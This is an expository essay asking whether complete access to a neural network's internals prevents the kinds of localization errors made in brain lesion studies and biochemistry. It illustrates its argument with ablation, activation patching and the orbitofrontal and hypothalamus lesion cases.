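# Whether complete access to a neural network's internals removes the causes of past localization errors

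## What is a localization error, and what does complete access to a network provide?

A localization error occurs when an investigator assigns a function to one part of a system, but a different part performs it or no single part does. Brain science has a long record of such errors, and they have also occurred in cell biology and genetics. Mechanistic interpretability researchers now assign functions to parts of artificial neural networks, claiming for example that some units detect curves in an image and others identify the indirect object of a sentence. Unlike someone studying a brain, anyone with a trained network's files can read every number in it, change any of them, and repeat any run exactly, which could matter a great deal.

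Whether complete access to a network prevents past localization errors from recurring depends on what caused them. It can prevent errors that came from imprecise tools, but not errors that came from a confused idea of what the researcher was looking for.

### Locating a function

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Discovering Complexity* (1993), in which the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how biologists and psychologists arrive at explanations in terms of parts and their interactions. They single out two strategies, decomposition and localization. In decomposition, the investigator supposes that some activity of the whole system results from a small number of simpler functions that interact only a little. The word also covers dividing the system itself into parts. In localization, the investigator then assigns each of the simpler functions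 to a particular component. The component can be spread through the system, but it must perform the function.

Bechtel and Richardson call both strategies heuristics. A heuristic makes a search manageable by assuming something about the answer, and it fails systematically wherever the assumption is false. Both strategies assume that the system can be divided into parts that each have their own function. Bechtel and Richardson distinguish three situations according to how far this assumption holds.

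The simplest kind of localization attributes a whole activity to one part. Biologists have at various times attributed vision to the posterior lobes of the brain and heredity to the cell nucleus. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, gives Paul Broca's 1861 claim that an area of the frontal cortex produces articulate speech as an example of this "simple" or "direct" localization. Such claims seldom survive, and "complex" localization usually replaces them, with several parts each contributing one operation and passing the result along. Carl Wernicke did this for language in 1874, when he distinguished various language tasks and placed them in different areas.

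The third situation is the integrated system, in which the organization of the whole helps determine what each part does, because the parts correct one another or feed back on one another. In the extreme case, a part removed and studied alone has no identifiable function. Bechtel gives a milder example, the macaque visual system. Felleman and Van Essen's 1991 map of it shows 32 regions with roughly 300 connections between them, about a third of the number possible. Most of these connections run in both directions. Despite this integration, some regions deal mainly with color and others with shape or movement.

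Philosophers disagree about what the third category means for localization and decomposition. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both. Bechtel had answered similar critics earlier, saying that they attacked too strong a version of the idea, in which parts must work in isolation. He argued that the parts of an integrated system still carry out specific tasks, but do so interactively. Both positions can be true of different systems, because integration comes in degrees. The economist Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" when each part's behavior is roughly independent of the others over a short time, and depends on them only in the aggregate over a long time. William Wimsatt proposed comparing the strength of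 interactions within parts to that of interactions between parts, and Bechtel and Richardson treat such a ratio as an estimate of how wrong a localization is likely to be.

Investigators can make two kinds of localization error. In what Bechtel and Richardson call false localization, the system does have parts with separate functions, but the investigator picks the wrong parts or looks at the wrong level. The more radical error is to assign functions to parts of a system that has no such division of labor.

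### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer performs a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the following description of this calculation.

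Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept for each token position. Attention layers then alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, and each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back in. An unembedding converts the final sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

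An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to get a "value". It also computes an attention pattern, which specifies how much each position should draw on itself and on earlier positions. For each position, the head adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies the total by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It contains neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said in 2021 that they had found MLP layers much harder to understand than attention heads.

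If one sets aside a rescaling step, the end of the calculation is a simple sum:

logits = *U*(*x* + *o*₁ + *o*₂ + … + *o*ₙ)

where *x* is the embedding, each *o* is the output of one component (a head or an MLP layer), and *U* is the unembedding matrix. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over addition, so every component has its own share of the logits, *Uo*ᵢ, and the shares add up to the total. To anyone who wants to locate functions this looks like a gift. The catch is that the outputs themselves are not independent. A component in layer 10 reads a sum that includes everything layers 1 to 9 have added, so *o*₂ may be what it is only because of *o*₁. The last step of a transformer adds up its parts as neatly as anyone could wish, and the steps before it can be as entangled as training has happened to make them.

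The most common experiment on such a network is ablation, which descends from the physiologist's lesion. The experimenter replaces a component's output with a value that does not carry its usual information, and observes what happens to the logits. (Later components sometimes offset part of the damage, an effect that researchers call self-repair.) A replacement is necessary because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for a component's output. One option is zero, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for the model. Other options are the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on some other input. Using the value from another run is also called activation patching. These replacements keep the network closer to its normal range, but they also delete less.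 *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs.

The choice of replacement value can matter very little or a great deal. When *Through the Looking Glass* replaced the components its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, zero, mean and resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When it kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled values. Zeroing inflated the survival rate by deleting the outputs that worked against the prediction. The experimenters had perfect control in both conditions, but they still had to decide what removing a part meant.

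### What complete access provides

Complete access is the ability to read every weight and activation of a network, set any of them to any value, and repeat a run exactly. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a short essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2021), gives the most hopeful account of its value. Olah says he has no real knowledge of neuroscience, but he is struck by how much easier his job is than a neuroscientist's, and he lists six advantages.

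The first is that Olah can record every neuron in a network responding to millions of images, without noise or fatigue, and can return to the same neurons the next day if he forgot something. A neuroscientist records from a limited number of neurons, with limited choice over which ones, during a limited number of stimuli. The second is access to the wiring. Neuroscientists work hard to obtain a connectome, the graph of which neurons connect to which, and even a finished one would not tell them how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. In an artificial network all of this is available, and Olah holds that one can, with effort, read algorithms directly from the weights.

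The third advantage Olah lists is that there are fewer neurons to study. Image recognition networks use copies of the same neuron at every place in the image, which is called weight-tying, and this can cut the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. Olah estimates that the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons and that early vision in InceptionV1, an image classifier, has about 1,000, few enough to study one by one. This is useful, but it is a property of certain architectures, and a large language model can be just as open to inspection without being small.

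The fourth advantage is a way to tell cause from correlation. A neuron that responds to pictures of dog heads may detect the whole head, or only ears, eyes, a way that fur parts, or something in the background that tends to accompany dogs. Olah addresses this with feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to make the neuron fire more strongly. Features appear in the final image because they made the neuron fire. If only an eye appears, for example, the neuron probably responds to eyes rather than whole dog heads.

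Fifth come interventions. Optogenetics lets neuroscientists silence or activate neurons with light, and Olah thinks it a great advance, but in a network anyone can do as much by assigning a number. He cites experiments in which researchers removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, blinded a game-playing agent to one particular enemy while leaving its other skills intact, and rebuilt a large piece of a vision network by hand and spliced it into the model. The last advantage is that everybody can study the same individual. Two neuroscientists who study the same species still have different brains in front of them, and the neuron that one of them reports is soon lost to both. Olah and his colleagues all know that unit 447 in a layer called 4c of the standard InceptionV1 detects cars, and they can build on that. (As a bonus he mentions the relief of not having to weigh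 an animal's suffering against the value of an experiment.)

Most of this list is hard to dispute, but under the fourth heading Olah admits a problem that the other five advantages don't solve. He writes that calling the dog-head problem one of correlation and causation perhaps understates it, because "we don't know what the space of likely functions a neuron might perform is". Testing two or three hypotheses against each other may not reveal the right one, because the experimenter may not have thought of it. Feature visualization helps by producing candidates that nobody had to think of beforehand. But somebody still has to interpret the picture, and Olah cautions about the constraints that experimenters impose to make the images legible. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, citing evidence that visualization methods can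 produce compelling structure that is only weakly tied to the computation it is supposed to explain.

*Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, is less hopeful. It argues that explanation in machine learning runs into the same problems as explanation in neuroscience, whose tools can fail even on fairly simple circuits, as they did when researchers applied them to a microprocessor. It also argues that understanding a circuit completely may require, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, because the effect of silencing several neurons together can't always be predicted from the effects of silencing each one alone. A network with only 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of components, about 10³⁰. An investigator with complete access can experiment on any of these sets but will never test most of them, and chooses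 which to test based on what they expect to find.

### What access leaves out

Reading every number in a network does not reveal what any of them represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a later note by Olah, compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which is code converted into a form a machine can run, with most of what made it readable to people removed. A trained network is, if anything, harder to understand, because nobody ever named its variables, whereas the programmer knew what the program's variables stood for.

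Researchers supply the labels themselves, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover some property of the input from the activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the linear version of this method is essentially the same as multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of interpreting brain scans. Both methods have the same weakness. Hu and colleagues stress that information an observer can decode from a system is not necessarily information the system uses. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorize the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. Better recordings do not close this gap and may widen it, because recording more activity lets researchers decode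 more information.

The weights also don't contain a description of the task. Somebody has to decide what the network is doing before asking which part does it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the search for a mechanism typically begins with characterizing the phenomenon. Bechtel illustrates what can go wrong when someone describes the task without studying the system. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at constant speed. An engineer who had to program a computer to do this would divide the job into a sequence of distinct operations. If he then looked in the governor for the parts that carry out those operations, he would not find them, even though nothing about the device is hidden. It has a spindle, two arms that swing outward as the spindle turns faster, and a linkage that closes the steam valve as the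 arms rise. These parts do different jobs from the operations he listed.

A researcher with complete access must still decide what to count as a part. The architecture is divided into neurons, heads and layers, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) states that a network's mechanistic components do not generally map neatly onto any of these. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) applies Bechtel and Richardson's two strategies to deep networks and finds single neurons poor units, because the arithmetic each performs is clear but its contribution to the whole is not. Elhage and colleagues show that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, would change the coordinates' values but leave the model's behavior the same. A researcher can therefore know every coordinate exactly without learning which directions in that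 space are meaningful.

Many researchers now look for units that are not parts of the architecture, such as features, which are properties that a network represents, often as directions in activation space. They have not settled how to find the right ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that the field needs clearer concepts, even after considerable work on one popular family of methods, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition; the best one may depend on whether the goal is to control the model, predict it or detect deception. Hu and colleagues conclude that the unit of explanation is itself a hypothesis that researchers should test like any other, which seems right whether or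 not one true decomposition exists.

All this applies only to people with access to the network's internals, which many people lack. The interpretability methods described here require activations, internal states or both, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) mentions. Companies with closed models generally let outsiders only send text and receive text back, so outside researchers have, in some ways, less access to these models' internals than neuroscientists have to a mouse's brain.

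### Sorting the errors

One can classify each of biologists' past localization errors by asking whether the investigators would still have made it if they had been able to read and set every internal quantity of their system but had kept their assumptions. If they would have avoided it, it was an access error. Otherwise it was a conceptual error, caused by the question they asked, the categories they used, or the way they drew conclusions from their results. The test holds only these kinds of assumptions fixed, so the investigators could still give up a factual guess that a measurement refuted.

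The two sorts of error are easy to tell apart in simple cases. If a surgeon cuts deeper than he realizes and credits the lost ability to the region he meant to remove, he makes an access error, because an accurate map of the damage would have corrected him. Bechtel and Richardson repeat an example of the other sort from the psychologist R. L. Gregory. If someone removes a resistor from a radio and the radio hums, he might conclude that the resistor is a hum suppressor. A full circuit diagram and a reading of every voltage won't change his mind as long as he believes that the function of a part is to prevent whatever happens in its absence.

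One may object that better data give investigators better ideas, so a man who could watch every current in the radio would soon stop believing in hum suppressors. Bechtel and Richardson give this objection a good deal of support. They think failed localizations can be as revealing as successful ones, and Bechtel considers it a major virtue of simple localizations that new evidence often shows both that they are wrong and how to revise them. The chemist Justus Liebig is an example, though his mistake concerned the steps of a process more than their place. In 1842 he worked out a complete scheme of animal nutrition from the composition of food and waste, assuming that animals only break substances down. Claude Bernard's data then removed both the error and the assumption by showing that animals also build substances up.

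But that does not always happen. Biologists who placed heredity in the cell nucleus had considerable evidence that some traits are inherited from the mother through the surrounding cytoplasm. According to Bechtel and Richardson, they dismissed this evidence as irrelevant. Their theory could not accommodate it.

So the objection holds for some errors but not others, and it is hard to tell in advance which. The test is still usable, because it concerns only what access accomplishes by itself, before anyone has a better idea. But the objection does show that some errors belong under both headings. Liebig lacked the readings that would have corrected him, and his view of animals also gave him little reason to want them. This report calls such errors mixed.

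## Do exact ablations prevent the errors that crude lesions caused?

Physiologists make lesions in animals' brains to find out what the damaged part does. For a long time they cut or sucked the tissue out, or burned it with an electric current through a fine wire. These methods destroy everything in the target area, including axons, the fibers that carry signals from neurons. Many of the axons in a region come from neurons elsewhere and only pass through, so anatomists call them fibers of passage. If an animal loses an ability after a lesion, it may be because the local neurons are gone or because two distant regions can no longer communicate.

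### The feeding and satiety centers

In 1940 Hetherington and Ranson showed that rats become obese after damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus, part of a small region at the base of the brain. *Bal Anand and John Brobeck and the Hypothalamic Control of Eating (II)* (Moran, 2014) describes what happened when Bal Anand, a doctor visiting Yale, tried to repeat this for the physiologist John Brobeck. Anand's rats stopped eating and died. His instrument was defective and delivered much more current than he intended, so the damage spread far beyond its target. Anand and Brobeck examined the brains, then systematically varied the size and place of the lesions in rats and cats. Small lesions on both sides of the lateral hypothalamus, which flanks the original target, were enough to stop an animal eating. In 1951 they named this area the "feeding center".

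Anand and Brobeck knew that many fibers pass through the lateral hypothalamus, but they had a reason to doubt that damage to those fibers stopped the rats from eating. Lesions of the same area a little farther forward or back would also be expected to interrupt fibers running lengthwise, yet they reduced eating for only a day or two. Anand and Brobeck also varied the order of the lesions. Rats that had grown fat after a ventromedial lesion stopped eating at once when they lost the lateral hypothalamus too, but a ventromedial lesion did not restart eating in rats that had already stopped. This suggested that the lateral area drives eating and the ventromedial area restrains it. In an influential 1954 review, Eliot Stellar argued for this pair of centers, one for feeding and one for satiety.

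Ungerstedt proposed another explanation in *Adipsia and aphagia after 6-hydroxydopamine induced degeneration of the nigro-striatal dopamine system* (1971). The nigro-striatal system is a bundle of axons that carries dopamine from the midbrain to the striatum, passing through the lateral hypothalamic area. Ungerstedt damaged the bundle on both sides of the brain, at several points along its course, using either electric current or 6-hydroxydopamine, a poison that selectively damages neurons that use dopamine and closely related transmitters. According to his abstract, as reproduced by SciSpace, complete destruction of the bundle caused a severe and lasting failure to eat (aphagia) and drink (adipsia). The animals also moved little, had difficulty starting any activity, and stopped exploring, so they may not have lost hunger in particular.

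To decide between the neurons and the fibers, researchers had to destroy one and spare the other. Excitotoxins, which kill neurons by overexciting them, make this possible. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) explains how one of them, ibotenic acid, works. It overstimulates glutamate receptors, glutamate and calcium accumulate, and the cell dies. These receptors are mainly on the cell body and its short branches, so axons passing through from cell bodies elsewhere survive. However, experimenters can't easily tell how far the toxin has spread.

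Grossman and Dacey (1978), with three colleagues, injected kainic acid, another excitotoxin, into rats' lateral hypothalamus. In their best-controlled group, eight rats received half a microgram on both sides, in a tiny volume infused over 12 to 15 minutes to limit its spread. These rats neither ate nor drank for 7.5 days on average. That average is too low, because the experimenters killed three of the rats on the tenth day, before they had recovered. Two control rats that received the fluid without the toxin kept eating. To check the dopamine fibers, the team compared ten more treated rats with ten unoperated ones and found almost the same concentration of dopamine in the striatum, about 8,600 nanograms per gram in both groups. After some early spasms passed, the treated rats explored eagerly and seemed to deal normally with other rats, while rats with electrical lesions hardly moved in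 the same enclosure.

*Ibotenic acid lesions of the lateral hypothalamus* (Winn, Tarbuck and Dunnett, 1984) compared electrical lesions with ibotenic acid lesions, which spare the passing fibers. Both stopped rats eating and drinking, but the effect was milder when the fibers survived, and only the electrical lesions left the animals immobile. Even after they recovered, the rats with fiber-sparing lesions responded abnormally to low blood sugar and dehydration. Anand and Brobeck were therefore partly right, because the local neurons do contribute to eating, but the passing fibers account for much of the severity of the original syndrome and probably for most of the immobility.

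*The rise, fall, and resurrection of the ventromedial hypothalamus* (2006) reviews a case in which researchers wrongly attributed a lesion's effect to damage outside the target. In 1973 Gold claimed that lesions confined to the ventromedial hypothalamus, known as the satiety center, did not cause overeating, and that earlier experimenters had seen obesity only because their lesions reached a neighboring bundle of fibers or a neighboring nucleus. Many researchers, who had learned to suspect such spillover, accepted this and dismissed the area. But anatomical studies before and after Gold's contradicted his claim. In nearly every published comparison, animals with ventromedial lesions ate substantially more than animals with damage to the structures he had blamed, and gained twice as much weight.

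Better tools could have settled which tissue was responsible in both disputes, but not what it was responsible for. The 2006 review attributes much of the obesity after ventromedial lesions to changed metabolism, which occurs even when the animals don't overeat, and it calls the idea of feeding and satiety centers outdated. An exact map of the severed fibers does not show that "satiety" is the wrong name for what an area contributes. The case is mixed, with an access error about the place and a conceptual error about the function.

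### The orbitofrontal cortex

The orbitofrontal cortex, which lies at the front of the brain just above the eyes, is a second and clearer case. Neuroscientists long believed that it lets an animal inhibit a response that is no longer rewarded. Their main evidence came from object reversal learning, a task in which a monkey learns that one of two objects hides food. The experimenter then hides the food under the other object and counts the errors the monkey makes before it switches. Monkeys without an orbitofrontal cortex made many errors. Researchers found similar deficits in people and rodents, and some attributed depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and psychopathy to a failure of this inhibition.

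Most of the monkey lesions were aspirations, in which a surgeon removes tissue by suction. Bell and Bultitude point out that a surgeon can hardly tell gray matter (cell bodies) from white matter (fibers) with the naked eye. Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, therefore repeated the experiment with excitotoxins. They made about 92 injections in each hemisphere in seven macaques and destroyed an average of 77 percent of the area. They compared these animals with twelve unoperated controls, and with three aspirated macaques and ten controls that the same laboratory had tested earlier using nearly identical methods. All the monkeys learned the first pairing equally fast. Over nine reversals, the monkeys with excitotoxic lesions switched as quickly as the controls, while the aspirated monkeys made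 far more errors.

The result was similar for fear. Macaques hesitate to reach over a toy snake for food, and in earlier work they lost this hesitation after their orbitofrontal cortex was aspirated. Macaques with excitotoxic lesions of the same area were as cautious as the controls.

The toxin did enough damage to make the same monkeys fail a third test as badly as the aspirated ones did. The monkeys learned which objects covered which of two foods, ate their fill of one food, and then chose between objects. Healthy monkeys switch to objects that cover the other food, but both lesioned groups switched much less. Rudebeck and colleagues also argue that this test is not merely easier to fail, because damage to another area, the ventral prefrontal cortex, impairs reversal learning but not performance on this test.

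They then tested the fiber explanation by removing a strip only 3 millimeters wide from the back edge of the orbitofrontal cortex in three monkeys that had already completed the tests. These monkeys became about as bad at reversals as those that had lost the whole area, and they reached readily past a moving toy snake. The strip also contained neurons, so cutting fibers may not be the entire cause. But the excitotoxic lesions had extended to the same boundary without producing the deficit, so the loss of local neurons alone does not explain it.

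It is still uncertain which fibers matter. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, aspirated the area on one side of the brain in three macaques and stained for an enzyme that marks fibers carrying the transmitter acetylcholine. The stain was weaker on the operated side in the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region farther up on the inner surface of the hemisphere that contributes to reversal learning. It was equal on both sides in the striatum, which makes most of its own acetylcholine. This shows that aspiration cuts fibers that could plausibly matter, but the team did not test behavior, and other bundles run through the same narrow passage. *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* instead compared scans of nine macaques before and after they learned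 reversals, and found changes in gray matter in the posterior orbitofrontal cortex and adjoining insula, and in three other frontal regions.

The results in rats and marmosets do not fit the macaque result neatly, and Rudebeck and colleagues suggest that these species' brains may distribute the functions differently. In macaques, though, this was a very clear access error. Anyone with a list of the severed axons would have known that the lesion extended beyond the orbitofrontal cortex, and would have had no grounds for crediting the cortex alone.

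### What an exact ablation removes

Ablating a component of a network directly changes nothing else in the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) state this precisely in *The Hydra Effect* by treating the network as a causal model, in which a function computes each quantity from its inputs. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Later quantities may change, but only because they depend on the one that the experimenter set.

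The residual stream makes the comparison with fibers of passage closer still. The stream is a running sum, so if a head normally adds *o* and the experimenter substitutes *r*, the sum immediately afterward is

new stream = old stream − *o* + *r*

Ablating an attention head leaves everything that earlier components wrote to the residual stream intact. It is therefore the counterpart of an excitotoxic lesion, and it spares passing information perfectly. Replacing the whole stream at some layer and position is the counterpart of aspiration, because it destroys the contributions of every earlier component at once. If the model then fails, it would be a mistake to attribute the lost function to that layer. Unlike the surgeon, the experimenter can perform either operation and knows which one they have performed.

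However, attention heads move information between positions, and a head may be relaying something that other components computed. Ablating the head stops that relay even if the residual stream is left intact. An ablation that removes only the head's own output can therefore still stop a task whose main computation happens elsewhere.

Researchers who can ablate a component exactly must also choose what to replace its output with: zeros (zero ablation), its average output (mean ablation), or its output on another input, usually picked at random (resample ablation). The result can depend heavily on this choice, as a small made-up network shows.

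Suppose a component writes the number 10 + *s*, where *s* is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. Three later units read this number, each for a different task. A sign unit recovers *s* by taking the sign of (value − 10). An offset unit doesn't need *s*, but works only if the value is within 1 of 10. A distance unit doesn't need *s* either, but works only if the value is exactly 1 away from 10, as it always is in normal operation.

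| Replacement | Value written | Sign unit | Offset unit | Distance unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11, according to the input | works | works | works |
| Zero | 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| Mean | 10 | fails | works | fails |
| Resample | 9 or 11, at random | fails | works | works |

Zero ablation of the component breaks both the sign and offset tasks, while mean ablation breaks the sign task but leaves the offset task working. An experimenter who used zeros would report that the component serves both tasks, and one who used the mean would disagree about the offset task. Neither experimenter caused accidental damage; their conclusions differ because they answered different questions. The offset unit needs a 10, which this component supplies. But the 10 never varies, so an engineer could build it into the offset unit and delete it from the component without changing any output.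 Whether the component performs the offset task therefore depends on whether supplying a constant counts as performing it.

The mean isn't a neutral value either, as the distance unit shows. The component's average output is 10, a number it never outputs. Mean ablation therefore puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation, and breaks a unit that didn't use the information the experimenter meant to remove.

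Resampling avoids this problem because it uses only values that the component really produces, but its results are noisy. If the replacement comes from an input with the same *s*, nothing changes, and the component appears to have no effect. McGrath and colleagues found this noise in a language model with 7 billion parameters when they replaced the outputs of whole layers with outputs from 15 other prompts. Averaged over the prompts, this reduced the ablated layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer to about zero, but individual replacements differed substantially. A single resampled run can therefore be a poor measure of a component's effect even if it is exactly repeatable.

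### Choosing the replacement

If the replacement value can do damage of its own, a natural remedy is to look for the value that does the least. Li and Janson propose this in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). The experimenter replaces the component's output with a single constant for all inputs, and chooses the constant that leaves the network performing as well as possible:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimizes the average over inputs *x* of *L*(*x*, *a*)

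where *L*(*x*, *a*) is the network's loss, a measure of its error, on input *x* when the component always writes *a*. The component's importance is the increase in average loss that remains even with the best constant. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so this increase is the cost of losing that information, with as little extra damage as a constant allows.

Optimal ablation therefore never gives a component more importance than the older methods do. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can yield a lower average loss than the best constant, *a*\*. The same holds for resampling if the experimenter draws the replacement without regard to the input. Each value drawn gives an average loss over inputs at least as high as *a*\* does, so the average across draws can't be lower either. The gap between an older method's result and the optimal one is the damage caused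 by the replacement value itself. In the invented network, writing 11 for every input is optimal. The offset and distance units keep working, and the sign unit is right half the time, which is the best possible rate without information about *s*.

Optimal ablation is a real improvement, but it adopts just one definition of removal. It assigns no importance to the component's role in the offset task, because that role is to supply a constant, which optimal ablation can preserve. The best constant also depends on which tasks the experimenter measures. For the sign task alone, 1,000 is as good as 11, since both make the sign unit output +1 every time, but 1,000 would wreck the other two tasks.

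Patching experiments raise the same difficulty as ablation. In a common design, the experimenter runs the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, then copies single activations from the normal run into the corrupted run to see which ones restore the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared ways of scoring the result and ways of corrupting the prompt, such as adding random noise to a key word's embedding or swapping the word for another. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that patching results can vary with both choices.

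Two experimenters can make the same exact intervention on the same network and reach different conclusions because they score the result differently. Suppose the corrupted run already gives the right answer a probability near zero, and they restore a component that works against that answer. The probability has almost no room to fall, so the experimenter who scores by probability will miss the component. The answer's logit has no lower limit and can still drop sharply, so the one who scores by logits will find it.

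These effects vary in size between experiments. *Through the Looking Glass* found that the replacement values mattered far more when replacing most of the network than when removing a few components. A result that holds under several choices of replacement values is much more reliable than one that depends on a single choice, and the extra runs are easy to do on a network.

### Patching part of an activation

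To test whether a network represents a feature as a particular direction in activation space, researchers patch only the part of an activation that lies along that direction, or within a subspace spanned by several directions, and leave the rest unchanged. This is more precise than any past lesion. But even if the output changes just as it would if the feature had changed, the network may not store the feature in that direction.

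Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be false. The patch may work through a route that is normally dormant, which means that it could affect the output but carries no signal in ordinary runs. A network with three neurons is enough to show how. Its input is a number *x*. The first neuron always equals *x*, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0, although the output depends on it strongly. The third equals *x*, and in ordinary runs it alone determines the output:

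output = 2 × (second neuron) + (third neuron)

For *x* = 1, the neurons are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For *x* = −1, they are (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1. We can patch from the second run into the first along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally. This shifts both neurons by the same amount until their sum matches the sum in the second run. The sum must fall from 1 to −1, so each neuron falls by 1, giving (0, −1, 1). The output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as when *x* = −1.

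The patch leaves the third neuron, which carries *x* to the output, unchanged, even though its effect on the output suggests that the network stores *x* in this direction. It uses a difference in a neuron that has no influence on the output to activate a neuron that is otherwise inactive. A search for the direction that changes the output most effectively may well find one like this. Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in real language models, both when the models identified the indirect object of a sentence and when they recalled facts. They also presented a case in which the method worked, where earlier analysis of the circuit had already indicated where to look.

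In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad. Some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it, so a test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but they accepted that the examples had moved the field forward.

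The reply weakens the claim that illusions of this kind are common, and it shows that "works partly through a dormant route" is a poor definition of a bad explanation. Such illusions are still possible, as the three-neuron network demonstrates. In that network, the patch produces the right output for a reason unrelated to how the network normally computes it. The error is conceptual, because the investigator can read and set every quantity and still draws the wrong conclusion from a correct result.

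Once a researcher suspects the error, complete access makes it easy to expose. The researcher can run the network on many ordinary inputs, see that the second neuron stays at 0, and patch the third neuron alone. Settling the equivalent question about the orbitofrontal cortex took new surgery on scarce animals, and neuroscientists still do not know exactly which fibers were responsible. Researchers ablating part of a network do not share the surgeon's uncertainty about what was destroyed. But they still have to decide what to substitute for the missing part, and check that the altered network produces its output by the same route as the intact one.

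## Does recording every activation reveal the missing intermediate steps?

Lesions and ablations show what a system can't do without one of its parts, but usually not what happens between the input and the output. Biologists who could not observe those intermediate steps had to infer them. Biochemists made two long searches for such steps. One found compounds that had been too short-lived to collect, while the other went on for years for a molecule that does not exist.

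### Two searches in biochemistry

Glycolysis is the chain of ten reactions by which a cell breaks glucose down into pyruvate. Each enzyme uses up the previous enzyme's product almost as fast as it appears, so early biochemists who analyzed a working extract of yeast or muscle found very little of the compounds in between. They solved this problem by using poisons to block particular reactions. Fluoride disables the enzyme for the ninth reaction, so the phosphoglycerates formed just before it pile up until there is enough to isolate. Iodoacetate disables the enzyme for the sixth reaction, so sugar phosphates pile up instead. A compound that accumulates might only be a by-product, but biochemists could check this by adding it to fresh extract and seeing whether it turned into the expected product. They had the complete sequence by about 1940.

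These biochemists were right about what kind of thing they were looking for. If they could have measured the concentration of every compound from moment to moment, they would not have needed poisons. Any mistakes they made about the sequence because they lacked these measurements were therefore access errors.

The other search concerned oxidative phosphorylation, which supplies about 95 percent of the energy oxygen-using organisms obtain, according to the biochemist Peter Mitchell's Nobel lecture (1978). In mitochondria, small bodies inside the cell, enzymes pass electrons from digested food along a chain to oxygen, releasing energy. Another enzyme uses this energy to attach phosphate to a molecule called ADP, making ATP, which powers most of the cell's work. Biochemists wanted to know what carries the energy from the electron chain to the enzyme that makes ATP.

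In 1953 Edward Slater proposed that a high-energy chemical intermediate carries energy from electron transfer to ATP production in mitochondria. The search for such an intermediate failed (Gideon, Jacob and Manoj, 2019). The idea came from processes like glycolysis, in which one enzyme produces a compound with a high-energy phosphate bond and the next enzyme transfers the phosphate to ADP. Mitchell's 1961 paper, *Coupling of phosphorylation to electron and hydrogen transfer*, describes how the orthodox theory extended this scheme to mitochondria. In this theory, electron transfer turns the link between two chemical groups, A and B, into a high-energy bond, written A~B, and breaking that bond drives the production of ATP.

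Something certainly stored the energy. *A protet-based model that can account for energy coupling* (2024) cites two-stage experiments, including some in which electron transport ran in the light and ATP formed afterward in the dark. But nobody found A~B. In *A Twentieth-Century Phlogiston* (1997), Douglas Allchin counts at least sixteen claims by biochemists to have isolated or identified such high-energy molecules. He concludes that an error is more than a lack of facts, because people have to construct it.

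Mitchell proposed doing without the compound. On his account, the enzymes that pass electrons along sit in a membrane and move protons (hydrogen ions) across it, so one side becomes more acidic and more positively charged than the other. The protons then flow back through the enzyme that makes ATP, and this flow drives it. At 25 °C, the force on the protons is

force = voltage across the membrane + 59 mV × difference in pH

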